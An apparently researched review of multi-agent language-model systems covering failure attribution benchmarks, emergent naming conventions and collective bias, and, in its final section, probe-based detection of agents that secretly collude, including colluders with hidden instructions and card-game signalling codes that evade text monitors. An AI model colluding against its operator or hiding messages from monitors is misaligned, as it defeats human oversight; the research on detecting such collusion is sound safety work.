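*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) tests how language-model agents store and use memories. To find weak stages in the memory system, it replaces one stage at a time with an *oracle*, which always supplies the right material. Earlier replacements stay in place, and each gain in accuracy is attributed to the latest stage replaced. The oracle delivers its material through the agent's normal channel so that a change in format doesn't affect the result. For example, the search tool returns the right memories whatever the agent searches for.

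When researchers replace the stages of a system with perfect versions one at a time, the credit each stage gets can depend on the order. Suppose an agent answers 40% of questions correctly, 50% with either perfect search or perfect reading of what it finds, and 90% with both. If the researchers replace search first, search gets 10 points of credit and reading gets 40. If they replace reading first, the credits are reversed. The Shapley value averages over both orders and gives each stage 25 points, but for ten stages it requires testing 1,024 versions of the system, compared with 11 for a single sequence.

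Better retrieval can also have harmful side effects. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) reports that irrelevant passages from strong retrievers mislead the generator more than those from weak ones, probably because they look more like an answer. *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) finds the same pattern among the top-ranked passages of more advanced retrieval systems. This is a self-defeating improvement only if the final answers get worse, and they may not, because a stronger retriever also finds more of the passages that contain the answer.

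The component that causes the most failures may be a poor one to repair. *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (2026) tested repairs to a pipeline of several language-model modules and found that correcting the module diagnosed as the bottleneck was the least effective repair, and that correcting earlier modules worked better. The result appeared in three families of agents and was statistically significant in two. The paper attributes it to later modules adapting to the errors they normally receive, much as the captioner's components had, but the evidence for this is a consistent trend rather than a direct test. An engineer who has found the weakest module should therefore also try repairing the modules before it, and compare the final answers.

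## Which agent or step caused a multi-agent failure?

In a fixed pipeline, engineers know which models ran and in what order, so they can simulate repairing each one in turn. In a multi-agent system, the order in which agents act is often determined during the task, and a failed run can leave dozens of messages to search. *Failure attribution* means identifying the agent and the step responsible. Most researchers now look for the *decisive error*, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) defined in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

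Let *Z(τ)* be 1 if a run *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let $\tilde\tau^{(i)}$ be the run that results from correcting step *i* and letting the agents continue from there. For a failed run, the decisive step is

$$i^*=\min\{\,i : Z(\tilde\tau^{(i)})=0\,\}$$

and the decisive agent is the one that acted at that step.

Suppose a user asks a team of three agents which of two suppliers would charge less for 500 chairs:

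| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinator | Asks the researcher for both suppliers' prices |
| 2 | Researcher | Reads the price lists and reports $40 a chair from supplier A and $38 from supplier B |
| 3 | Coordinator | Sends the prices to the analyst |
| 4 | Analyst | Works out totals of $20,000 for A and $19,000 for B |
| 5 | Coordinator | Tells the user to buy from B |

Supplier B charges $38 per chair only on orders of at least 1,000. For 500 chairs it charges $45 each, or $22,500 in total, so the user should buy from A. The decisive error is the researcher's misreading at step 2. The failure becomes visible at step 5, but the analyst's arithmetic was correct and the coordinator's advice followed from the totals. Correcting the totals at step 4 or the advice at step 5 would also have produced the right answer, which is why the decisive error is defined as the earliest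 such step.

### Judging from the log

Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When from the logs of 127 multi-agent systems. It contains 184 failed runs, and human annotators marked the decisive agent and step in each. Of these runs, 126 come from systems assembled by software and average about 9 steps, while the other 58 come from systems designed by people and average about 29 steps.

They tested three ways of using a language model as the judge. In the *all-at-once* procedure, the judge receives the whole log and outputs the agent and step responsible for the failure. In the *step-by-step* procedure, it receives one more step of the log with each call and predicts whether the decisive error has occurred yet. In *binary search*, it predicts which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this on that half until one step is left. For a log of 29 steps, all-at-once takes one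 call to the judge, step-by-step takes up to 29, and binary search takes about five.

In 2025 the best accuracy for identifying the responsible agent was 53.5%, from the all-at-once procedure, and the best for identifying the step was 14.2%, from the step-by-step procedure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that judges need the wider context to decide which agent is responsible, but struggle to find one specific step in a long text. The prompts also caused some of the errors. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) numbered the steps and added a short version of the annotators' instructions, which raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the long logs from 6% to 24%.

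Newer models do much better, especially on short logs. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report these accuracies:

| Judge | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
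| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |

The percentages for long logs are all multiples of 1/28, so a single log moves a score by almost 4 points and the ranking of the models means little. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on all 126 short logs. These models found the marked step in 45% to 50% of the logs, compared with 12% for random guessing.

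Small specialised models can compete with large general ones. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18.18%. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) scores steps without generating text, and took 79% less time than the fastest method that uses a language model.

A judge's activations may also contain information about the failure that its answer leaves out. Zheng and colleagues trained probes to recognise the decisive step from the activations of small open models. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the best probe found 48% of the decisive steps annotators had marked in short logs, compared with 14% for the best prompt. However, the probes, unlike the prompted models, were trained on labelled examples from the same benchmark, so they may partly have learned where annotators tend to put the label.

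On some logs, a rule can often find the failing step without using the log's content. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested such rules, including one that always names the last step. On three sets of logs from τ-bench, where a single agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop, that rule was right 67% to 96% of the time and beat every other method tested. On Who&When, the best rules of this kind were right on only 16% of the short logs and 12% of the long ones, so the scores of recent models there do reflect some skill.

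A failure may also have no decisive action to find. Naagarajan and Streif checked 596 failures in the τ-bench logs for an action that had put the goal out of reach, and only 66 (11%) contained one. In the rest, the agent had stopped too early, and the label marked the point where it stopped.

### What the log leaves out

A judge could read the chair log perfectly and still miss the error. The log contains the researcher's report but not the price list, so it doesn't show the condition on B's price. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, argue that Who&When has this gap throughout. It records what the agents wrote, but not the full prompts, earlier messages and tool results that each agent received. They estimate that people can't reliably attribute at least 21% of its failures from these logs.

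To measure the effect, they collected 220 failures with complete records from three systems, one of which is a single agent whose modules they treated as components. They then hid parts of the records from a judge that could look up individual steps:

| Records available to the judge | Agent correct | Step correct |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system or its settings | 57% | 23% |
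| No agent inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The paper's headline gain of up to 76% in step accuracy is the relative increase from the bottom row to the top one, or about 13 percentage points. Complete records are clearly worth keeping, but the judge still named the wrong step 70% of the time. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Early errors were the hardest to find. In Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs a fixed team of agents, step accuracy was 8% for errors early in the run and 52% for errors late in the run.

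These figures also come from tests in which the judge had the correct answer to the task. Without it, step accuracy on the complete records fell from 30% to 26%. A developer investigating a user's complaint may not have the correct answer.

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues define the failure step as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If an agent whose job is to catch errors misses one, they blame that agent. Suppose the chair team had a fourth agent that was supposed to check all prices against the original lists before step 5 and didn't. The failure step would still be the researcher's misreading under Zhang and colleagues' definition, but it would be the missed check under Chen and colleagues'. Either would be reasonable to fix, but a judge that is right by one definition can be wrong by the other.

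### Several defensible causes

Experts may disagree about which agent or step caused a failure even when they use the same definition and have complete records. One reviewer of the chair log might say the coordinator should have asked for the price of 500 chairs at step 1, while another might think any competent researcher would have checked.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how common such disagreement is. For its benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently read 289 logs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16% were marked by all three, 28% by two, and 56% by only one. In one type of case, one expert expected the agents to search the web first, while another thought it was acceptable to start by writing code.

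MP-Bench therefore asks for a ranking of suspicious steps instead of a single answer. The researchers run a judge three times, rank the steps by how often it names them, and compare this with the ranking by number of experts. If $g_r$ is the credit for the step in place *r*, which is higher when more experts marked it, the score is

$$\text{nDCG@5}=\frac{\sum_{r=1}^{5} g_r/\log_2(r+1)}{\text{the same sum for the best possible ranking}}$$

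A step ranked third counts half as much as it would if ranked first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short logs and 0.44 on long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. In and colleagues conclude that the poor results on earlier benchmarks came from assuming a single cause, not from a lack of ability in the models.

The evidence supports part of this conclusion. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Who&When failures and found the label uncertain in 14. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 7% of the uncertain cases and 53% of the others, so doubtful labels do lower the scores. But GPT-5 still missed almost half of the cases with clear labels, and a score of 0.44 on long logs is far from a perfect ranking. MP-Bench may also overstate how much experts disagree about decisive errors, because they could mark any number of steps, and some steps that only one expert marked may have been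 marked by mistake.

Many of the uncertain cases involved several attempts at the task in one run, each with its own error. In others, two agents shared the blame. In one run, Magentic-One's orchestrator told its web-browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist. Instead of reporting this, the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated. Correcting either agent might have helped, and a label that names only one of them doesn't show that the failure involved both.

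Taxonomies of failure describe such breakdowns better than a single label can. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes the best-known one for multi-agent systems, MAST, which sorts failures from more than 1,600 logs into 14 types. Poor coordination and faulty system design were as harmful as individual models' mistakes. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) reports that another taxonomy, AgentRx, comes with 115 failed runs in which people marked the critical step. A taxonomy can show a team that most of its failures involve, say, missing checks, but not that adding a check would have prevented any particular failure.

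Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) make a broader version of this objection in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They point out that most published explanations of agent failures come from a judge who reads a finished log and names the problem. They argue that anyone who blames an earlier part of a run for a failure should change that part, continue the run, and report what happened, or use a method that others have checked in this way.

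### Rerunning the system

Ma and colleagues' method, DoVer, does this automatically. A language model splits a failed run into separate attempts at the task, picks a suspect step in each, and rewrites the orchestrator's plan or instruction at that point. The system then continues from each edited step three times. The edited runs succeeded 17.6% of the time for failures from Who&When tasks, 27.5% for easier tasks of the same kind, and 49% for maths problems.

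Ma and colleagues counted the diagnosis as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeeded, and as refuted if the agents carried out the edit but made little or no progress. On the Who&When tasks, about 60% of the tests were inconclusive, usually because the agents didn't carry out the edit. In one case, the browsing agent was told to jump to the bottom of a page but had no tool for it. After the researchers added that tool and improved PDF handling, DoVer solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

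An edited run may also succeed by luck. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, correct for this with a placebo. They restore the system to its state before step *t*, replace the agent's action $a_t$ with a proposed correction $a'$, and let the agent continue five times. Then they do the same with the original action. If *Y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the *causal repair* is

$$\hat\rho(t,a')=\frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}Y_j(t,a')-\frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}Y_j(t,a_t)$$

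The placebo is important because failed runs can succeed when restarted without a correction. Canale and Soulis used 62 failures by single agents in a simulated shop's back office, chosen because the agents rarely recovered when restarted before their first irreversible action. Even so, when they restarted these runs at a random step with no correction, 27.7% succeeded. If that rate held for DoVer's tasks, a useless edit would pass its two-out-of-three test about 19% of the time.

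In one of the 62 failures, an agent had paid a customer's refunds but sent an incomplete email. Seven of the 13 models that diagnosed the failure proposed a corrected email at step 43. All five continuations with the corrected email succeeded, compared with one of five with the original, so the causal repair was 80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead proposed changing the amount of a refund one step earlier. None of the continuations with that change succeeded, compared with three of five without it, so its diagnosis scored −60. A benchmark that counts only exact matches would give this diagnosis zero, the same score as any other wrong step, even though it was only one step off.

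Across all 62 failures, Grok 4.7 had the highest average repair, at 51 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at 32. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These results come from one simulated workplace, and nobody has yet shown that they hold for teams of agents.

A repair can succeed without fixing the original cause. Correcting the advice at step 5 of the chair log would fix the result, but the researcher would still tend to misread price lists. Canale and Soulis limit this problem by allowing only one replacement action and deleting any explanatory text from it, so that the judge can't give the agent a plan. In 17 of their failures, the agent had never opened an attached image. A good repair was often to open the image, which even models that couldn't read images could propose.

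When two errors interact, correcting only one may not prevent the failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide credit between interacting steps. It also samples a new action from the same agent instead of writing a correction, and measures how the probability of each outcome changes.

Researchers can cause a failure deliberately so that they don't have to search for its cause. *Who&When Pro* replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserts an error and lets the run fail. This produced 12,326 failures with known causes, although inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

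### The cost of a fair comparison

Reading a log can take a single call to a model, but testing every step of a 30-step run with five corrected continuations and five placebos per step would take 300 continuations. Each would be about half a run long on average, so together they would equal about 150 full runs. Testing only the three most suspicious steps would take 30 continuations.

The system must also be able to restart from the middle of a run. Ma and colleagues couldn't use the published Who&When logs for this, because messages alone don't restore an agent's browser, files or memory. They had to collect new failures with saved states, and modifying two agent frameworks to support restarts took considerable engineering work. If the agents send real emails or make real payments, reruns also need a simulated environment.

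An imperfect restart can produce a misleading result. For example, if a web page has changed since the original run, every continuation will get the new version. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) points out that averaging over more reruns reduces random noise but can't generally remove this kind of systematic shift. Canale and Soulis therefore repeat every recorded action up to the chosen step and check that each result matches the original exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to report such checks routinely. In one of their own checks, restoring the position of a random-number stream made all 24 cases match the live run.

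Reruns add little to scores on existing benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues let their judge test its suspicions by rerunning the system, its step accuracy rose only from 30% to 33%. That score measures agreement with human labels, but a developer who wants the system to work cares more about whether correcting the blamed step fixes the failure.

### What a developer can rely on

A current model is a reasonable guide to which agent to examine first. It identified the right agent in 57% to 82% of the Who&When tests, though random guessing would be right a third of the time in a team of three. Its choice of step is only a lead, because that choice is wrong about half the time on short logs and more often on long ones. The model also relies on a log that may contain false statements by the agents.

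Asking several models from different companies which step caused the failure helps, especially if developers look first at the steps the models agree on. On MP-Bench's long logs, the best combination of three models scored 0.50 with one answer from each, while the best single model scored 0.44 with three answers. Developers should save each agent's complete input, the tool results and the system's settings from the start, because these may be impossible to recover after a failure. Saving the system's states is worth the extra work when its failures can do serious harm.

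The developer can then rerun the system with and without a correction to each of the two or three most suspicious steps. If a correction clearly raises the success rate, it is worth making, even if reviewers would disagree about which agent was to blame. The developer should then try it on other tasks, since a correction that fixes one run may not help with the next. If no correction helps, an agent may lack a tool it needs, or the problem may be how the team is organised.

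A model that diagnoses failures well after a run may be worse at preventing them during one. Canale and Soulis also had models watch runs as they unfolded, with one chance to replace an action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol's average repair on the same 62 failures fell from 45 points to 31, partly because it often intervened too early, and the agent could still make the same mistake later. The three other models they compared this way showed no significant change.

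## Can a group of models behave as no single member does?

Failure attribution means looking for an agent or a step that went wrong. But a group can also do something unwanted when every agent acts sensibly at every step. For example, it can settle on a biased choice that none of its members seemed to favour. The best-known evidence comes from a simple naming game.

### The naming game

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested whether language models can agree on a convention when nobody asks them to. Each group had 24 agents, all copies of one model. For each interaction, the software picked two agents at random, and each chose one of the same ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed the agent's last five interactions and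 told it to maximise its own score. It described a game between two players and never mentioned a group, so the agents had no reason to seek agreement across the group.

Even so, with all four models, the groups settled on a single letter. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so within about 15 rounds of 24 interactions each, and Llama 2 took longer. Some letters won much more often than others, and these letters differed between models.

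When Llama 3 agents could use the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose A from the start, and so did their groups. The main experiment used ten letters, which didn't include A. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents showed no significant preference among these on their first choice, with nothing in memory, yet their groups still favoured particular letters.

### From balanced choices to a biased group

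To find the source of the bias, the researchers cut the choice to two names, Q and M:

| Model | First choices of M, tested alone | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |

None of the first choices differed significantly from an even split. The result for Claude's groups is weak, because 40 tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The other three results are clear. A slight preference that the test missed can't explain Llama 3's result, because its first choices leaned, if anything, towards Q.

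For Llama 3.1, the researchers followed the agents' choices step by step:

1. On the first interaction, agents chose M 50.8% of the time.
2. On the second, they kept a name that had matched 99.4% of the time, and switched after a mismatch 97.3% of the time. Overall they chose M 48.7% of the time, which is still close to even.
3. On the third, a preference for M appeared.

The preference shows up in pairs of mirror-image memories, where swapping Q and M turns one memory into the other. An agent with no preference would treat the two alike:

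| Memory of two interactions | Chose M | Chose Q after the mirror-image memory |
|---|---|---|
| Played M against Q, then Q against M | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Matched on Q, then played Q against M | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Played Q against M, then matched on M | 100% | 99.6% |
| Matched on M twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |

The gap is largest for agents that had twice failed to match a partner. These agents usually chose M if their last partner had played M, but chose Q less than half the time if their last partner had played Q.

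Across these eight memories, M's share rose to 56.3%. If two agents choose independently at that rate, both pick M about 32% of the time and both pick Q about 19%. Since agents nearly always keep a name that worked, M's lead tends to grow until the whole group uses M.

### Committed minorities

The researchers also tested how hard it is to overturn a convention. They started with groups in which every agent remembered only one name, then made some of the agents use the other name every time. The table shows how many of these committed agents it took to convert the rest:

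| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. The figures for models are rough because each comes from three to ten runs. For three of the four models, the researchers counted only conversions within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might succeed given more time. But an attacker who wanted to change a group's convention could need anything from one agent to most of the group, depending on the model and the names.

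### Testing one agent more thoroughly

Flint Ashery and colleagues write that collective bias is "not easily deducible from analyzing isolated agents". That is true if the analysis covers only an agent's first choice, but researchers can also measure how a single agent responds to mirror-image memories by giving it a made-up history.

The same three researchers and a fourth extended this idea in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025). With two names and a memory of up to five interactions, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. They recorded a model's probability of choosing each name given each memory, then used these probabilities to simulate whole groups without running the model again. The simulations closely matched groups of real agents for the three combinations of model and word pair they compared.

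For very large groups, they replaced the simulation with an equation. Let $s_k$ be the share of agents with memory *k*, and let $T_{ij\to k}$ be the probability that an agent with memory *i* ends up with memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*. Then

$$\frac{ds_k}{dt}=\sum_{i,j}T_{ij\to k}\,s_i\,s_j-s_k$$

The sum counts the agents with memory *k* after an interaction, and the last term subtracts those that had it before. Every $T_{ij\to k}$ comes from the model's responses, which the researchers recorded one agent at a time. The naming game is therefore evidence against testing agents only with an empty memory. It doesn't rule out explaining a group from its members' behaviour, as long as the explanation includes how the members meet, just as an explanation of a pipeline has to include its connections.

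The explanation also has to account for how the agents' memories change during the game. Llama 3.1 agents lean slightly towards Q on their second choice, so predicting the winner from that choice alone would give the wrong answer. Testing an agent on every possible memory is rarely feasible. In the original game, with ten letters, there are about 10 billion.

### Other models and larger groups

Flint and colleagues tested GPT-4o, QwQ-32B, Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 70B on eleven word pairs, such as "his" and "her". In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen or reverse an individual preference, or create one where there had been none. Llama agents tested alone preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". The four models had nearly identical tendencies on "his" and "her" when tested alone, but QwQ and Phi groups converged on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups converged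 on "his".

Bias also grew with the size of the group. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", 63% of the smallest groups shown and 100% of the largest settled on "African". Above a threshold size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. A test on a small group can therefore miss a bias that would be certain in a large one.

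These models are newer than most of those in the original experiment but well behind current ones. Work from 2026 has mainly changed which agents interact with each other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reuses the stored probabilities from the same four models, so it adds no evidence about newer ones. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) places 16 agents on fixed networks, with three neighbours each, and checks their first choices for bias. The Llama results show that this check can't detect a preference that appears only after agents have memories.

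It's also unclear how much the game reveals about agents at work. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) points out that the experimenters supplied the reward for matching, and such rewards are known to produce conventions. An agent that buys supplies for a firm might have instructions to "get a good deal" while also trying to help the seller's agent, with no score for either. The naming game can't show which norms would form among such agents. The paper also argues that a shared name counts as a norm only if similar groups could have settled on a different one. By that definition, groups above the threshold size have no norm, even though all their members agree.

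### Coordination or shared training?

Copies of one model may act alike because of their shared training, without influencing one another. In the naming game, the first choices serve as a control for this. Agents with empty memories split about evenly between Q and M, so the group's later agreement comes from interaction rather than from training alone. Training does explain why agents treat the two names differently once they have memories, so the name they agree on depends on both training and interaction.

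Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg raised a different objection, that models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) asked several models whether they were facing one player or a population, and every answer was one player. They also argue that a model following a memorised script would not give up an established convention when a minority pushed for another.

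The group's choice of name is even harder to explain by recognition of the game, because no account of the game specifies which name should win. In the original experiment, groups also came to favor some random six-character strings over others, though individual agents had chosen them about equally often. Recognition is a better explanation for the habit of repeating a name that worked, since a model could have learned that from descriptions of similar games. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept this possibility.

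Anagnou and Salge propose testing any group by removing the agents' means of rewarding or punishing one another and seeing whether the shared pattern disappears. If the pattern remains, and the group never maintained it in the past, it probably comes from training or the environment.

### Measuring coordination

In the naming game, researchers know what agreement would look like. Riedl developed tests for cases where they don't, and tried them on the guessing game in which ten agents had to make their numbers add up to a hidden target. One test asks whether the state of the group predicts its next state better than the individual agents do:

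$$S=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_{k=1}^{n}I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

Here $V_t$ is the group's error in round *t*, and $X_{k,t}$ is agent *k*'s guess, measured against an equal share of the target. *I* is the number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another.

Suppose two agents each guess high or low, equally often, and the state of the group is whether their guesses differ. If that state always carries over to the next round, it gives one bit of information about the next state. Neither agent's guess gives any information on its own, so *S* = 1 − 0 = 1. Now suppose the agents always make the same guess, and the state is that guess. If this state also always carries over, it gives one bit, but so does each agent's guess, and *S* = 1 − 2 = −1. A positive score is a sign of synergy, but a negative one is inconclusive, because the formula subtracts shared information once for every agent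 that has it.

A second test measures synergy in pairs of agents directly, but the result depends on how synergy is defined. If a group succeeds only when two agents both guess high, and each guesses high at random half the time, the two guesses together give 0.81 bits of information about success and each alone gives 0.31. One common definition treats that 0.31 as redundant, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas describe another definition, which counts only what someone could reveal about the outcome without revealing anything about either guess, and which gives 0.31 bits of synergy. They recommend checking results with a second measure.

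Guesses can also move together without coordination, because all the agents see the same "too high" or "too low" feedback and have instructions to use the same search strategy. Riedl compared the real scores with scores from shuffled data, in which guesses were no longer matched to the right agent or moment. Riedl also ran a stricter control that subtracted the behaviour of simple programs that follow the feedback and ignore one another.

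Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents. A third of the groups got a plain prompt, a third got a different persona for each agent, and a third got personas and an instruction to think about what the others might guess. In the main analysis, the pair test found significant synergy in 32% of groups, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. But when he sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two and applied the stricter control, only the groups told to think about others passed, with a *p*-value of 0.025. When he used a simpler correction for trends over time, those groups failed and the other two kinds passed.

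This is modest evidence of coordination, since the result depends heavily on which control is used. The simple programs also don't fully separate coordination from shared training, because they aren't language models. A more direct control would give each agent feedback recorded from a different group. The agents would have the same training and see the same kind of feedback, but they couldn't affect one another.

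The three prompts led to similar success rates. Across groups, however, synergy was associated with success when redundancy was also high. Riedl interprets this to mean that agents need to differ in what they contribute while pursuing the same goal.

### Groups that communicate in words

*Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) argues that systems rich enough to produce complex behaviour are usually too opaque to understand, but that groups of language-model agents are an exception because they interact in ordinary language. Researchers can use the methods developed for single models, and can also read the agents' messages, ask the agents why they acted, and examine the files and tools they leave for one another. They can also edit an agent's written memory and rerun the system to see what changes.

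Riedl's game gives some support to this view. One agent wrote that its guess of 8 would help cover the lower part of the range if anyone else picked 9 or 10. A researcher who saw only the guesses would have had to infer this plan.

The naming game is a harder case. The researchers had a complete record of every choice, but asking the agents would not have revealed the bias, or even that a convention existed, because the models treated the game as having only two players. The bias became clear when they compared responses to mirror-image memories. Najarro and colleagues themselves warn that agents' accounts can be deceptive or incomplete, and recommend checking them against other evidence.

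Written memories make such experiments possible, since a researcher can swap two names in an agent's history and ask it to choose again. But extending the memory in the two-name game from five interactions to ten would raise the number of possible histories from 1,365 to about 1.4 million. Agents that keep notes and hold long conversations have far more possible histories, so researchers would have to concentrate on those the group actually produces.

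## Can the activations of several models be read together?

Unlike the agents in the naming game, some agents may deliberately leave their plans out of their messages. In *collusion*, some agents in a group secretly work together towards an outcome their operator wouldn't approve. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of collusion in the agents' activations. Its framework, HELIOS, runs a probe on every agent and combines the scores into one test of whether any agents in the group are colluding.

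### Testing for an unknown subgroup

If the researchers suspected particular agents, they could compare how likely the scores would be if those agents were colluding with how likely they would be if everyone were honest. Since they don't know whom to suspect, they make this comparison for every possible group and keep the largest ratio:

$$\Lambda(s)=\frac{\max_{G}\,\max_{\delta>0}\;p_{G,\delta}(s)}{p_0(s)}$$

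Here $p_0(s)$ is how likely the scores *s* are if all the agents are honest, and $p_{G,\delta}(s)$ is how likely they are if the members of group *G* collude, which raises their scores by *δ*. A large ratio is evidence of collusion.

The likelihood ratio test detects collusion at least as often as any other test with the same false-alarm rate when only one group and one value of *δ* are possible. This guarantee no longer holds when the group and *δ* are unknown. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best in every case, and they suspect that none exists, because the best choice depends on how many agents collude and how much each one's score rises.

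Take six agents whose scores are standard normal when they are honest, meaning that the scores average 0 and about two-thirds of them fall between −1 and 1. One simple test uses the largest score. Another adds up the six scores and divides by √6, so that the result is also standard normal when everyone is honest:

| Scores | Largest score | Scaled sum |
|---|---|---|
| One agent at 3, five at 0 | 3 | 1.22 |
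| Five agents at 1, one at 0 | 1 | 2.04 |
| Threshold for 5% false alarms | 2.39 | 1.64 |

The largest score reveals the single unusual agent but misses the five slightly unusual ones, and the scaled sum does the opposite.

The likelihood ratio test has the same trade-off. With normally distributed scores, it amounts to finding the group with the highest sum of scores divided by the square root of the group's size. This maximum is 3 in the first case and 5/√5 = 2.24 in the second. But six agents form 63 possible groups, counting single agents, and one of them may score highly by chance. The threshold for 5% false alarms must therefore be between 2.39 and 3, so this test also misses the five agents at 1.

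Another option is to average the likelihood ratio over all the groups instead of taking the maximum. Chan and Walther (2011), in *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio*, compared the two for signals that affect a run of neighbouring measurements. Averaging was best for all but the shortest runs, where it was only slightly worse than the maximum. Agents have no natural order, so the result is only a rough guide here.

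### Committees, other tasks and card games

Rose and colleagues tested five ways of combining the agents' activations on a benchmark called NARCBench. In its first setting, CORE, four agents on a committee choose between two options, such as which patient should receive a liver. In half of the 100 runs, two of the agents have secret instructions to push for the worse option and a private channel in which to plan. The researchers trained their probes on the 36 collusive runs in which both agents complied.

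They then applied the probes, without retraining, to the other two settings. TRANSFER has six kinds of task, including code review, stock recommendations and news writing. STEGO consists of card games in which one colluder passes information to a partner through ordinary-looking table talk. Each pair invents its own code, so a monitor has no fixed wording to search for.

The results are in AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the best and worst of the five methods for each model:

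| Model | TRANSFER, best | TRANSFER, worst | STEGO, best | STEGO, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.93 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 0.86 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The main result, an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on the card games, uses whichever method worked best for each model. An operator would have to choose a method beforehand, and a poor choice could lower the AUROC considerably. Activation Alignment, which measures how similar the agents' activations are, was the best method for GPT-OSS in both settings but the worst on TRANSFER for the other three models. For GPT-OSS on the card games, the worst method was Deception Split, which subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.

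A method with a high AUROC can still miss most collusive runs when few false alarms are allowed. With Llama on TRANSFER, the best method caught only 38% of collusive runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. That figure is rough, because with 36 honest runs a 1% limit allows no false alarms. With eight Qwen agents in each run instead of four, the best AUROC on TRANSFER fell from 0.88 to between 0.64 and 0.74, depending on how many colluded, though it stayed at about 1 on the card games.

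A monitor could find evidence of collusion in the table talk if it knew what to look for. After seeing examples of similar signalling, Claude Sonnet 5 caught all 20 collusive games with no false alarms. When the examples came from the committees instead, which is closer to what the probes had trained on, it caught 11. The probes' advantage is therefore greatest when nobody knows what form the signalling will take.

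### Collusion without instructions

The colluding agents in NARCBench were instructed to collude. To test whether the probes also detect collusion that arises without instructions, Rose and colleagues used a task in which two agents accept or reject each other's work over ten rounds. A bug limits the length of messages, so neither agent can send enough for the other to check the work properly, but the agents sometimes accept each other's work anyway.

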